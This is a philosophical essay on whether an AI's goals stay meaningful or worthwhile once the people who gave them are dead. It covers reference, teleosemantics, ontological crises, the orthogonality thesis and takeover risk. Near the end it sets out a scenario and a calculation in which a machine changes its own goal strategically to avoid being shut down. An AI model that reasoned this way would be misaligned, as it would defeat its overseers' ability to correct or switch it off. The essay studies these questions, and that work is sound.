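One answer is that a goal means what the designers' words mean. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain how words come to refer with an example. Luke, a student, has read one short article, which wrongly credits the mathematician Giuseppe Peano with proving that arithmetic is incomplete, and he texts this claim to a friend. Some ants crossing a patch of sand happen to trace the same sentence. The ants' marks aren't about anyone, but Luke's sentence is about Peano, and it is false because Kurt Gödel found the proof.

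Luke's word refers to Peano because he got the name from a writer, who got it from other people, in a chain that leads back to Peano himself. Luke's beliefs can't explain the reference, since the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. Saul Kripke developed this historical account in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), where the chain begins with a kind of baptism that attaches a name to a thing.

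Hilary Putnam reached a similar conclusion by imagining Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both believed the same things about what they called "water". But the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids each community had been talking about.

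If Kripke and Putnam are right, killing the speakers doesn't change what their words referred to. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) stresses that the start of the chain linking a word to its referent is a historical fact that doesn't depend on the present speaker and may even predate her birth. Nobody now knows what texts in Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, mean, but the tablets still record whatever the scribes wrote on them.

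*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that a new inscription can inherit its meaning from an original through a suitable causal connection, with no human oversight. A photocopier left running after human extinction would therefore still produce meaningful pages. But if a program picks single words at random from its source texts, the words are meaningful, while the strings it makes of them don't seem to be meaningful sentences. A goal that a machine put together this way might mean nothing even while people were alive.

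Putnam also noticed that speakers rely on living experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but "beech" still refers to beeches when they use it, partly because they defer to people who know trees. After an extinction, a machine would have no botanists to defer to. It could still defer to what botanists had meant, as historians defer to the Romans about what a denarius was. But if a tree halfway between a beech and something else evolved in ten million years, nobody would be left to decide what to call it. The goal of growing beeches would have an unsettled borderline, as most goals already do.

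What a word refers to can also change over time. In an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, and Europeans who misunderstood it applied it to the island. If only machines still used the word "paperclip", they might gradually come to use it for something else. Their goal would then be different, but they would still have one.

Some instructions stop applying when people die, though not because the words lose their meaning. Suppose a machine has to keep a house tidy by the standards of whoever lives there. Once the house is empty, nobody's standards apply. If the instruction was instead to keep it tidy by the standards of the family who lived there in 2026, the machine can still follow it long after they are gone. The difference resembles the one between judging a world by its own inhabitants' attitudes and judging it by ours. The first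 instruction depends on people constitutively, because its designers made the residents part of the objective.

An engineer who asks for as much energy as possible because she believes it is always good for someone has asked for energy. Her belief explains why she wanted it but doesn't change what the word refers to. Designers may object that by "energy" they meant energy that somebody could use, but Luke's case counts against them. He intended to talk about whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and he still talked about Peano.

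### The history of selection and training

Engineers can also ask for energy and end up with a machine that pursues something else. One might find out what such a machine is aiming at by looking at the process that shaped it, as teleosemantic theories do. These theories try to explain how a state of mind can be mistaken. Suppose cats usually cause Joan to think there's a cat outside, and one evening a small fox causes the same thought. If the thought is about whatever causes it, it is about cats or small foxes, and Joan hasn't made a mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

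The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes theories in which what a state represents depends on its function, usually whatever natural selection or a similar process selected it for. Ruth Millikan's version focuses on how the rest of the system uses the state. When something small and dark moves past a frog, a signal from the frog's visual system makes its tongue shoot out. Earlier frogs that did this left descendants because they caught food, so the signal means that food is there. If a metal pellet sets off the signal, the frog has made a mistake.

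If every fly died tomorrow, frogs would still have the same signals with the same content. Similarly, if training gave a machine the goal of making paperclips, the later death of its trainers wouldn't change how it was trained. Critics of teleosemantics often bring up Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a human being created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman seems to have thoughts, but has no history to give them content. A machine that has killed its makers differs from Swampman because it still has that kind of history.

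The deaths could matter on one version of the theory, which holds that only recent selection determines a function. Some philosophers adopt this version because functions can change. Penguins' flippers, for example, no longer have the function of flight, even though selection once favoured their ancestors' forelimbs for flying. A machine that kept learning after an extinction would get its feedback from its own mines and factories, and its goal might slowly come to be about whatever that feedback rewarded. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a related idea from Nicholas Shea, that even Swampman's states would acquire content once he began to learn from his surroundings. On either view, the machine's goal would change without becoming empty, and nothing in the process would steer it back towards people.

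In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) applies these ideas to language models and argues that a model's training determines what counts as success for it. The first stage of training rewards a model for predicting the next word in a text, whether or not the text is true. Later training on human feedback may favour honest and helpful answers, in which case the truth of an answer helps explain why the model learned to give it.

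Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard the news and nobody retrains the model. The answer "Warsaw" still succeeds if the model's task is to predict what people write, but it now fails if the task is to name the capital, by a standard that hasn't changed since training. If everyone then died, Poland would no longer have a capital, so any city the model named as the capital would be wrong. Its answers could be wrong only because the task would still have the content that people gave it.

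Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that human feedback can connect a model's internal states to the world, even if the model has only received text. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) doubts that rewarding a system can give it meanings of its own. Discussing a robot that learns to communicate, it argues that the programmers supplied the standard for the robot's "success". If so, the machine's purposes come from people. But a purpose can outlast the person it came from, just as a will keeps its meaning, and executors carry it out, after the person who signed it has died.

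A bigger difficulty is that a training history may fit several goals. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. Fred Dretske, another advocate of teleosemantics, noted that the magnets could have the function of indicating safe mud or just of indicating magnetic north, since selection favoured both together. Training similarly favours helping people and winning their approval together, as long as raters approve only of what helps. Either goal would depend on people, since a machine could neither help anyone nor win approval after an extinction. But the two goals would call for very different treatment of living people.

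### Reading a goal from the machine itself

An engineer who has lost a machine's training records may be unable to tell what it values by examining it, because a description of its circuits doesn't usually reveal what its values are about. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, lists this among the hardest philosophical problems in getting a machine to learn human values. He describes a paperclip machine that gets a reward whenever its camera shows a large pile of clips. If it tapes a photograph of clips in front of the lens, whether it has cheated or succeeded depends on whether its goal is about what the designers intended, about paperclips, or about the data from the camera.

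Petersen is sympathetic to Daniel Dennett's suggestion that there may be no definite answer about what a simple system's goal is. As the system gains more ways of sensing and responding to the world, fewer interpretations of its goal fit. If the machine's reward also depends on the feel of wire going in and the sound of clips landing on the pile, a photograph is no longer enough to earn it, and it becomes more plausible that the machine wants paperclips.

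If the content of a machine's goal depends only on what is inside the machine, it does not change when the last person dies, because the machine still uses the same model of the world and the same procedure for scoring plans. If the content also depends on the machine's links with its surroundings, the deaths matter only if people were among those links. For example, a machine that checked its clips by asking an office worker whether the clips held paper would lose one of the things that tied its goal to clips, but a machine that used a camera and scales would not.

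Work on language models shows how hard it is to say what an internal state is about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal picture of the board, and its moves changed when researchers altered that picture. But according to the overview, matching internal states to things in the world doesn't establish that the states represent those things.

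Landau and Keren object to the claim that different models are converging on a single representation of reality. They argue that two models may organise their inputs in similar ways even when it is unclear what either represents. Larger models also offer more opportunities for chance correlations, and when researchers corrected for this in 2026, much of the apparent convergence disappeared. Landau and Keren recommend studying what the rest of the system does with a state.

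Williams discusses experiments of that kind. Researchers found a pattern of activity that a model added to its processing when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same pattern while the model was processing "China" pushed it towards "Beijing", though the intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. This is evidence that the model uses the pattern, but the pattern could be tracking either real capitals or words that usually appear together. Williams suggests looking at cases where the two differ. Australia's capital is Canberra, but "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney". Researchers could adjust the model's states to fit either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which adjustment improved its answers more.

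These experiments concern facts about cities, and a goal would probably be harder to identify. But none of the methods requires people to be alive for the content to exist. The same is true of two other recent accounts of meaning in language models. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that even if text alone doesn't give a model's words reference, the model might still capture what the logician Gottlob Frege called sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense, because they present it in different ways. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the models get around the grounding problem without solving it, and notes that all their training material came from people. The models therefore depend on people, but for writing that has already been done.

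### A goal that turns out to be about nothing

A goal can also fail while everyone is alive, if the thing it is about doesn't exist. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) imagines a machine told to maximise the number of humans whose souls go to heaven. It first encourages compassion and church attendance, then reaches a complete scientific understanding of humans and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark thinks any goal based on our present understanding of the world, such as making human life as meaningful as possible, might turn out to be undefined in the same way.

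A better understanding of the world does undermine the machine's goal here, as the argument from valuers requires, but on Tegmark's account an energy maximiser would be among the machines least likely to lose their goals. He says that the only goals we can now program that are guaranteed to stay well defined are those stated in physical quantities, such as energy. He adds that humans don't seem to be the best solution to any well-defined problem in physics, so a machine with such a goal could probably do better without us.

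His guarantee may be too strong. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects. The agent then can no longer score anything, even though its goal is purely physical.

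An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and how those things behave. When the agent adopts a new model, a utility function written for the old one may not apply to the new states. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and proposes translating each new state into old ones and using the utilities already assigned to them.

### De Blanc's corridor

In De Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can step left or right, stays put if it walks into an end wall, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so it scores the four squares 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then it discovers the corridor has five squares.

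1. The agent writes both models as tables. For each action $x$, a table $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from each square to each other square, and a table $A$ gives what the agent would see from each square. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

2. It looks for a translation $\phi$ that turns each new square into a set of probabilities over the old squares, and another, $\phi^{-1}$, that goes from old to new. The second need not be an exact inverse of the first.

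3. It tests the pair by making predictions in a roundabout way. It translates a new square into old ones, works out the result of a step in the old model, and translates that back. The answer should match what the new model predicts directly, and the translated squares should look the same to the agent:

$$\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi\approx T_1^x \qquad A_0\phi\approx A_1$$

4. It runs the same tests in the other direction, from old to new and back. It adds up all the mismatches, using a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities called the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

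5. It starts with random translations and keeps making small changes that reduce the total mismatch. De Blanc ran this search ten times and kept the best result.

6. It scores each new square by translating it into old squares and averaging their scores.

In the best translation, the two ends of the new corridor correspond to the two ends of the old one. The second square corresponds to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. The middle square, which has no obvious counterpart, is split almost evenly between the old second and third:

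| New square | Old second square | Old third square | Old right end | Translated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fifth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent should therefore stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. If its goal had been to stand on the old second square, the translation would have scored the new second square 1 and the middle square about 0.5, although nobody had said the goal could be half achieved there.

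The translation isn't perfect even for this corridor. A step to the right from the middle square leads to the fourth, but by the roundabout route the agent would give the fourth square a probability of only about 0.36 and expect to reach the right end about half the time. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it works only for a certain class of models and would take too much computation for large ones.

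Still, the procedure shows that a goal can survive a change in the agent's model of the world. The translation depends only on the structure of the old and new models, so the agent doesn't need to ask anyone what the goal was for.

### The same problem in people

*Ontological Crisis in Humans* (Wei Dai, 2012) describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot models the world as everyday objects such as coins, sofas and pets. A prankster upgrades this model to one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function takes as input a list of objects with shapes and colours, which the new model doesn't provide.

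Wei Dai thinks people are in a similar position. We divide the world into ourselves, other people and inanimate matter, and our values apply to those categories. Our everyday model treats the amount of pain a person feels as a simple property of that person, but physics has no such property. We keep the everyday model and use physics only for limited purposes, such as building a bridge, so we never have to decide exactly which movements of particles count as pain. Wei Dai doubts that this would work in a future where people had many copies of themselves or merged into group minds, and suggests that there may be no principled way to translate our values.

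Some readers saw no crisis. One remarked that learning that apples are made of atoms had never made them hard to eat, and another pointed out that a thing can be real without being fundamental. Apples and pain are probably real in this way, because facts about particles could in principle determine where there is an apple or a pain. If Tegmark's machine is right, souls aren't real at all, so the old goal wasn't about any arrangement of particles.

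Losing faith in God may be the closest human parallel. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* treats it as a clear case of an ontological crisis, in which a believer's goals become obsolete and the person has to rebuild them. Wei Dai disagrees, since a world of people and matter without God is much like the believer's world with one thing removed. Most people who lose their faith still care about their families, but they already did when they believed, while the soul-saving machine may have had no goal besides saving souls.

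### What the machine would do afterwards

The machine that has stopped believing in souls could reinterpret its goal using de Blanc's method, which would look for states in the new model that behave and appear like the old ones. In the old model, when a compassionate person dies, her soul goes to heaven, where no camera can see it. In the new model, she dies and nothing further happens. The two events look identical to the machine, so the translation would probably match them, and the machine would get credit for every compassionate person who died. A translation can preserve whatever protection the old goal gave people, but it doesn't add any, so the machine would have no more reason to keep people alive than it had before.

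The machine might instead fall back on another goal. Suppose its designers told it to save as many souls as possible and, if two plans would save equally many, to choose the one that produces more energy. A reader of Wei Dai's post observed that a lower-priority preference almost never affects what an agent does, because two plans nearly always differ slightly in how well they serve the higher one. The designers might therefore never have seen the machine act on its preference for energy. Once it dropped souls from its calculations, it would choose plans only by how much energy they produce.

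Or it might become indifferent, though this is less likely than it sounds. Let $p$ be the probability it still gives to the existence of souls, and $N$ the number that reach heaven if they do exist. If every outcome is worth zero without souls, the expected utility of a strategy $s$ is

$$EU(s)=p\,E[N\mid s,\text{ souls exist}]$$

Reducing $p$ from one half to one in a billion reduces every strategy's score by the same factor, so the best strategy remains the best. The machine would go on filling churches as long as $p$ was above zero. If $p$ were exactly zero, all its strategies would tie, and it would have no reason either to kill people or to avoid killing them. What it did then would depend on how the program broke ties, and it might simply continue with the plan it was already carrying out.

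Finally, it might crash, like the robot that collected change. LessWrong's entry on ontological crises mentions that a machine might lose all ability to understand the world and so pose no threat. People would be safe from that machine if it crashed before harming them, but its designers would probably repair it or build a version that could cope with new physics.

Gillis, in *The Orthogonality Thesis Ontological Crises*, is more hopeful. He argues that a machine able to do pioneering science would have to let its values drift as its understanding changed, so it wouldn't remain a paperclip maximiser for long. A machine too rigid to allow this would be unable to make the discoveries it needed, and people could stop it. De Blanc's corridor example suggests a third possibility, since the agent there revises its model and keeps its goal. Gillis accepts that many dangerous machines would remain.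 Even if every capable machine's values drifted, people would be safer only if those values drifted towards caring about them.

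## Whether a worthless goal gives an agent reason to stop

Suppose the energy machine keeps its goal through every change in its physics and is as good at philosophy as at engineering. It concludes that energy is worth nothing in a Solar System where nobody can use it. According to the argument from valuers, the machine will then hold back. This assumes that a belief about what is worthless can change what an optimiser does.

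Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, ask readers to imagine that a powerful paperclip maximiser is about to turn them into clips, but first lets them argue against it. They could save themselves by pointing out a mistake in its arithmetic, if it had made one. Otherwise, they would have to show that sparing them would lead to more paperclips. Telling the machine that paperclips are pointless would not help.

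### Wanting energy and wanting what is valuable

In the 1930s, a museum in Rotterdam acquired *The Supper at Emmaus*, believing it was a Vermeer. In 1945, Han van Meegeren confessed that he had painted it. Visitors who simply liked the picture could go on liking it, but those who wanted to see a Vermeer no longer had a reason to look at it.

Machines could differ in a similar way. One machine might want something that is in fact valuable, such as people's health, without having any view about value. Another might want whatever is valuable, and pursue energy only because it believes energy is valuable. A third might want energy whether or not it is valuable. The argument from valuers directly affects only the second machine.

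That machine wouldn't even need to find the argument convincing. Take the earlier choice between 12 units of energy with nobody alive and 10 with everybody alive. Let $q$ be the probability that energy is worthless without valuers, and suppose that each unit is otherwise worth 1. The machine that wants value expects $12(1-q)$ from removing everyone and 10 from sparing them, so it spares people if

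$$12(1-q)<10,\quad\text{that is, if } q>\tfrac{1}{6}$$

The machine that wants energy removes everyone, even if it is certain that $q$ is 1.

An engineer could therefore try to build a machine that pursues whatever is valuable, but it would protect only the valuers favoured by its theory of value, and these might not be human. A bad philosophical argument could also mislead it. If someone persuaded it that health was worthless, it would stop caring for the sick, while a machine that simply wanted people to be healthy would keep caring for them. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that good people are more like the second machine. They care directly about their children and about honesty, and he thought that caring only about doing right, whatever that turned out to be, was a kind of fetish.

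### The orthogonality thesis

According to the orthogonality thesis, even an extremely intelligent machine could want energy whether or not energy has any value. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at more or less every point. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence in this sense could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that a possible combination may still be hard to engineer.

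David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If he was right, the belief that energy is worthless can't stop a machine that has no desire to avoid worthless things. But Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire for energy could override them, or a machine could become highly intelligent without acquiring them. The machine might even work so differently from us that it has nothing corresponding to a belief or a desire. There may also be moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being that understood them, but a machine could plan superbly and lack the faculty needed to understand them.

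In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal isn't too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. The complexity condition excludes, for example, a goal that would take five planets' worth of material to write down.

Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal its designer chooses. No computer could run AIXI, but we can imagine asking it to design a machine that could exist and would serve the same goal. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that, for some goal $G$, even AIXI couldn't design such a machine. They also have to say that no training or evolution could produce an efficient machine with that goal, and that a human society couldn't build one in a million years, however much it wanted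 to. Even a well-resourced society determined to achieve $G$ itself would, on their view, have to fail.

If $G$ is controlling as much energy as possible, these denials are hard to believe. The claim about what a society could achieve supports the thesis less than the others do, because the thesis concerns final goals and a society might pursue $G$ only to escape a threat. Armstrong also points to the variety of human motives, which have produced saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. He thinks that if people can build human-level AI, they can give it any goal that some human has had. He claims only to have made the thesis more likely for machines that people could actually build, not to have proved it. His arguments don't predict which goals such machines will have.

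### What consistency rules out

Someone might reply that a machine filling an empty galaxy with energy would be irrational, however well it planned. Consistency does rule out some goals, such as one from Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) that both requires and forbids paperclips shorter than 20 nanometres.

Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Bostrom replies that this man could still be an excellent planner. Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) considers what life would be like for such a person, named Hortense. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified that day and cancel, so she has to arrange for thugs to drag her there, and on Tuesday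 she will know every detail of the plan. Petersen thinks Hortense's goals really change twice a week. Street thinks a coherent version of this indifference is possible in a being who still feels pain on Tuesdays but doesn't mind it.

The energy machine has no such conflict, because it wants more energy every day. In this respect it resembles an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants to maximise suffering, which Allan Gibbard used against Korsgaard in 1999. This Caligula's beliefs are true and his plans fit together, so he can torture people without contradicting himself. Street thinks that reasons depend on a creature's own attitudes, so she accepts that he would have reason to torture people. But she stresses that he would be very unlike any real person. The historical Caligula probably had other attitudes that gave him reason to stop.

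The argument from valuers may sound so persuasive because people usually care about more than one thing. A woman who has devoted her life to accumulating energy probably also cares about her friends, or about not having wasted her time. Someone who tells her that the energy is useless can appeal to those concerns, but a machine may not have them.

Alan Gewirth tried to show in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that consistency requires more than this. His argument runs roughly as follows.

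1. Whenever I act, I have a purpose that I regard as good.
2. I can't achieve my purposes without some freedom and well-being.
3. So I must claim a right to freedom and well-being.
4. I must claim this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
5. So I must accept that every other agent has the same right.

Armstrong reports that A. Kornai takes this argument as a starting point for work on the morality of AI. If it worked for machines, the energy machine would have to respect people, because they are agents too. But the third step is doubtful. Both players in a tennis final need to win to get the trophy, but neither has to claim a right to win. Similarly, a machine can need its power supply and defend it fiercely without thinking that anyone would wrong it by cutting the cable. Korsgaard's claim that people who make choices must value everyone's rational nature faces a similar difficulty.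 Caligula can value his own power of choice because it lets him arrange tortures, and care nothing for his victims' power of choice.

### Petersen on inherited goals

Petersen argues that a superintelligence might become ethical because of how it would have to acquire its goal. The instruction "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips in a computer simulation, or clips that could never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into more clips. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the machine has to learn what its goal is.

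It is hard to see how anyone could learn a final goal, because learning requires a standard of correctness. If the standard is a further goal, that was the real final goal all along. Without a standard, any change of goal is arbitrary. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. He suggests that the standard could be coherence among everything an agent believes and wants, which is too formal to count as a goal itself. When Scrooge comes to value cheer over cash, we think his values have improved, not just changed.

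Coherence also has to hold over time. A machine relies on its future selves to carry out its plans, so it wants them to share its goal. A program can copy and redesign itself, so no sharp line separates its future selves from its descendants. On Petersen's view, a shared goal connects them.

The machine will then realise that its human designers come earlier in the same chain. They wanted paperclips to hold paper, so it will conclude that its goal is to make useful ones. Even if a mad scientist built it to take revenge on a former boss, no sharp line separates her goals from those of other people. The machine will therefore look for coherence among everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks this plausibly is ethical reasoning.

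This is close to what the argument from valuers needs, because the machine works out what its paperclips are for and changes its plans. But the inference from descendants back to designers is doubtful. The machine wants its descendants to share its goal because that will get it more of what it wants. Knowing what its designers intended gives it no similar reason to adopt their goals, unless it already wants to do what they intended.

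Petersen could reply that the daughter already knows what she wants, while the machine is still finding out. In that case, someone has to build the machine to treat its designers' intentions as evidence about its own goal, as in an assistance game.

Petersen estimates a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, but he admits that his argument doesn't cover a goal simple enough to specify completely, such as making as many paperclips as possible of an exact alloy, shape and size. If a machine with such a goal could become superintelligent, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble". A goal defined in terms of energy is an even more likely example, because physics already defines the units.

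### Whether intelligence includes judging one's goals

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) question whether a machine could be clever enough to take over the world and still be unable to question its goal. They say that the usual argument for danger combines the orthogonality thesis with the premise that humans could not control superintelligent machines. They argue that the premise about control requires general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If the meaning of "intelligence" changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

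A chess program considers only moves on the board. To threaten humanity, it would have to look beyond the game and realise that it could win more often by seizing the electricity supply or killing its opponents. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't then also consider whether winning matters. An adult does this when she lets a small child beat her at chess.

Müller and Cannon make the same point with a superintelligent program for the board game Go. People who fear such a program expect it to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, but they don't expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning. Müller and Cannon think it arbitrary to expect only the first realisation, though they accept that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could still do great damage.

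In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the program can consider any thought a human can. It will reject some of these thoughts because they are false, just as an intelligent being rejects the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Müller and Cannon's list includes the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If a program's utility depends only on the number of games it wins, and the killing wouldn't change that number, then this thought is false because the killing has zero utility.

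Häggström also accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal. But to decide whether another goal would be better, it needs a criterion, and its current goal supplies one. A paperclip maximiser that considers switching its goal to preserving ecosystems will judge the change by whether it would lead to more paperclips.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow view. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been more like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He concedes this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes a machine can have the kind of stable final goal in dispute.

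Wolfhart Totschnig questions that assumption in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it can pursue a fixed goal without human guidance. Philosophers usually reserve the word for agents that can choose their own goals. Totschnig argues that a machine with general intelligence may well change its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. Ontological crises make this more plausible, since they show that a new model of the world can unsettle a goal. But a machine that chooses its own goals could choose one that is worse for people, just as a person who gives up stamp collecting after learning more about the world may take up big-game hunting.

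According to Häggström, greater intelligence would guarantee morality only if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but gives it some probability, and accepts that, if true, it would defeat most of his reply.

Even then, people might not survive. If hedonism is the objective truth about morality, the machine would turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second, and human brains are far from optimal for that. Häggström quotes Bostrom's proposal that, if people can still choose the machine's values, it should convert almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but leave the Milky Way for us. A universe of hedonium would contain an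 enormous amount of pleasure, so a machine could agree that value depends on conscious beings and still replace us.

### Understanding morality without caring about it

Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that Müller and Cannon confuse the ability to reason about morality with the motive to be moral. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and always give correct moral advice, but if its only final goal is to maximise paperclips, it has no motive to follow that advice.

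Moral internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily motivates to some degree, may seem to close this gap. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 41 per cent of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards internalism, while about 45 per cent favoured its denial. About 65 per cent favoured moral realism.

Internalists have to explain amoralists, people who understand morality well but feel no motivation to act on it. A strong internalist says that an amoralist who calls cruelty wrong isn't making a genuine moral judgement. The amoralist may only mean that other people call it wrong. Describing her this way doesn't change how she behaves. Likewise, Dung argues, if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that it wasn't making a sincere moral judgement. The same would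 be true of a machine that wrote a brilliant essay arguing that energy is worthless without valuers and then went on enclosing the Sun.

The philosopher Peter Railton raises a different objection. He suggests that the abilities to respond to evidence and to moral considerations develop together, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, machines may acquire moral abilities by default as they become more intelligent. Dung thinks that this still concerns abilities, and that a critic of orthogonality has to show that a system can't learn certain abilities unless it has particular goals.

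Dung finds some evidence against the idea that a worthless goal gives an agent reason to stop. It comes from reinforcement learning, where engineers choose a reward and the system learns to collect it. Some video-game programs have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this earned points. But Dung leaves open whether a machine could learn everything a superintelligence can do from any reward at all. If it couldn't, critics of orthogonality would have a better argument, though they would still have to show that the goals a machine needed for learning included concern for people.

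### Essays that make evaluation part of intelligence

Some writers claim that telling good from bad is part of intelligence itself. In one version of this claim, a superintelligence would spare humanity because it recognises objective value, but an agent can recognise value without caring about it.

In *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, Morari (2026) calls the paperclip maximiser a logical contradiction. He argues that a machine needs an accurate model of the world to control it. That model has to include the machine and the systems it depends on, so the machine will see that destroying those systems would frustrate its own goals. Morari anticipates the objection that an agent can know this and not act on it, as smokers know that smoking may kill them. He replies that a smoker's knowledge and impulses are poorly integrated, which is a failure of intelligence that a superintelligence wouldn't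 share.

But the smoker wants to live, and her craving is defeating that desire, so better integration would help her. The energy machine has no desire for people to live, so making it more integrated wouldn't help them.

The appeal to dependence is weak for a different reason. A machine that needs people only as suppliers can replace them. Morari replies that no machine could replace its whole environment, since there is no shortcut for predicting some processes, such as weather and ecology. A machine might therefore always depend on things it can't control, but those things need not include people.

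Morari also argues that any complicated goal breaks down into subgoals that conflict, as a company's sales and operations departments do, and that managing these conflicts amounts to ethics. A machine dividing its silicon between solar collectors and computers would face such a conflict, but it could resolve it even in an empty Solar System.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes a more limited claim, that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. Its reason is that they learn from human writing, which contains people's values along with their knowledge. The paper argues that a model asked to design a system that maximised paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training would make that answer plausible, except perhaps the many commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment.

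The same paper argues that a strict maximiser, without such values to guide it, would run into the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what is relevant. If it tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites and nesting birds, then every way of dealing with each, and then how these measures might interact, and no physically possible computer could finish the task.

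But a capable machine wouldn't have to consider everything. Chess programs can't examine every possible game, but they beat people by searching selectively. A paperclip maximiser needs to judge what matters for making paperclips, which doesn't require moral values. The argument about language models is more plausible, though further training can change which answers a model is likely to give. If such a model spared people, it would be because it had learned human values, not because it had worked out that its goal was worthless without people.

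### When a machine changes its own goal

A machine that found its goal worthless might rewrite it, but it would have to choose the new goal by the standard of the old one. The machine with 100 units of energy to divide between people and its store keeps all 100 if its goal counts only stored energy. It would give people one unit and store 99 if energy counted only while somebody was alive. But it has to decide whether to change goals while it still has the first one, and by that goal storing 100 units is better than storing 99, so it doesn't change.

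Bostrom calls this motive goal-content integrity and considers it, in a sense, more fundamental than self-preservation. A program that can copy itself may lose little when one copy stops running, as long as the others still pursue the same goal.

He also lists exceptions. An agent might want to have a certain kind of goal, as when someone wants to become compassionate. It might discard a part of its goal that takes up a lot of storage and will hardly ever matter. Or it might change its goal because others can see the goal and will treat the agent differently if it changes.

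Miller and colleagues develop this last exception. They say that a machine is most likely to change its goal when the change would serve its old goal, the machine cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its goal. In their opening story, a paperclip maximiser of about human intelligence realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites itself to care equally about paperclips and about what its programmers want. It later adds human flourishing to its goals, and no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it has the power to do so.

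Suppose that the energy machine is in a similar position. If it keeps its present goal, it has a probability $r$ of avoiding shutdown and storing 100 units. If it visibly changes its goal to stored energy multiplied by the number of people, its engineers will certainly leave it on. It will then keep 50 people and store 50 units. By its present goal, the change is worth making if

$$50>100r,\quad\text{that is, if } r<\tfrac{1}{2}$$

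For example, if the agent has a one in ten chance of avoiding shutdown, it expects 10 units if it keeps its goal and 50 if it changes the goal.

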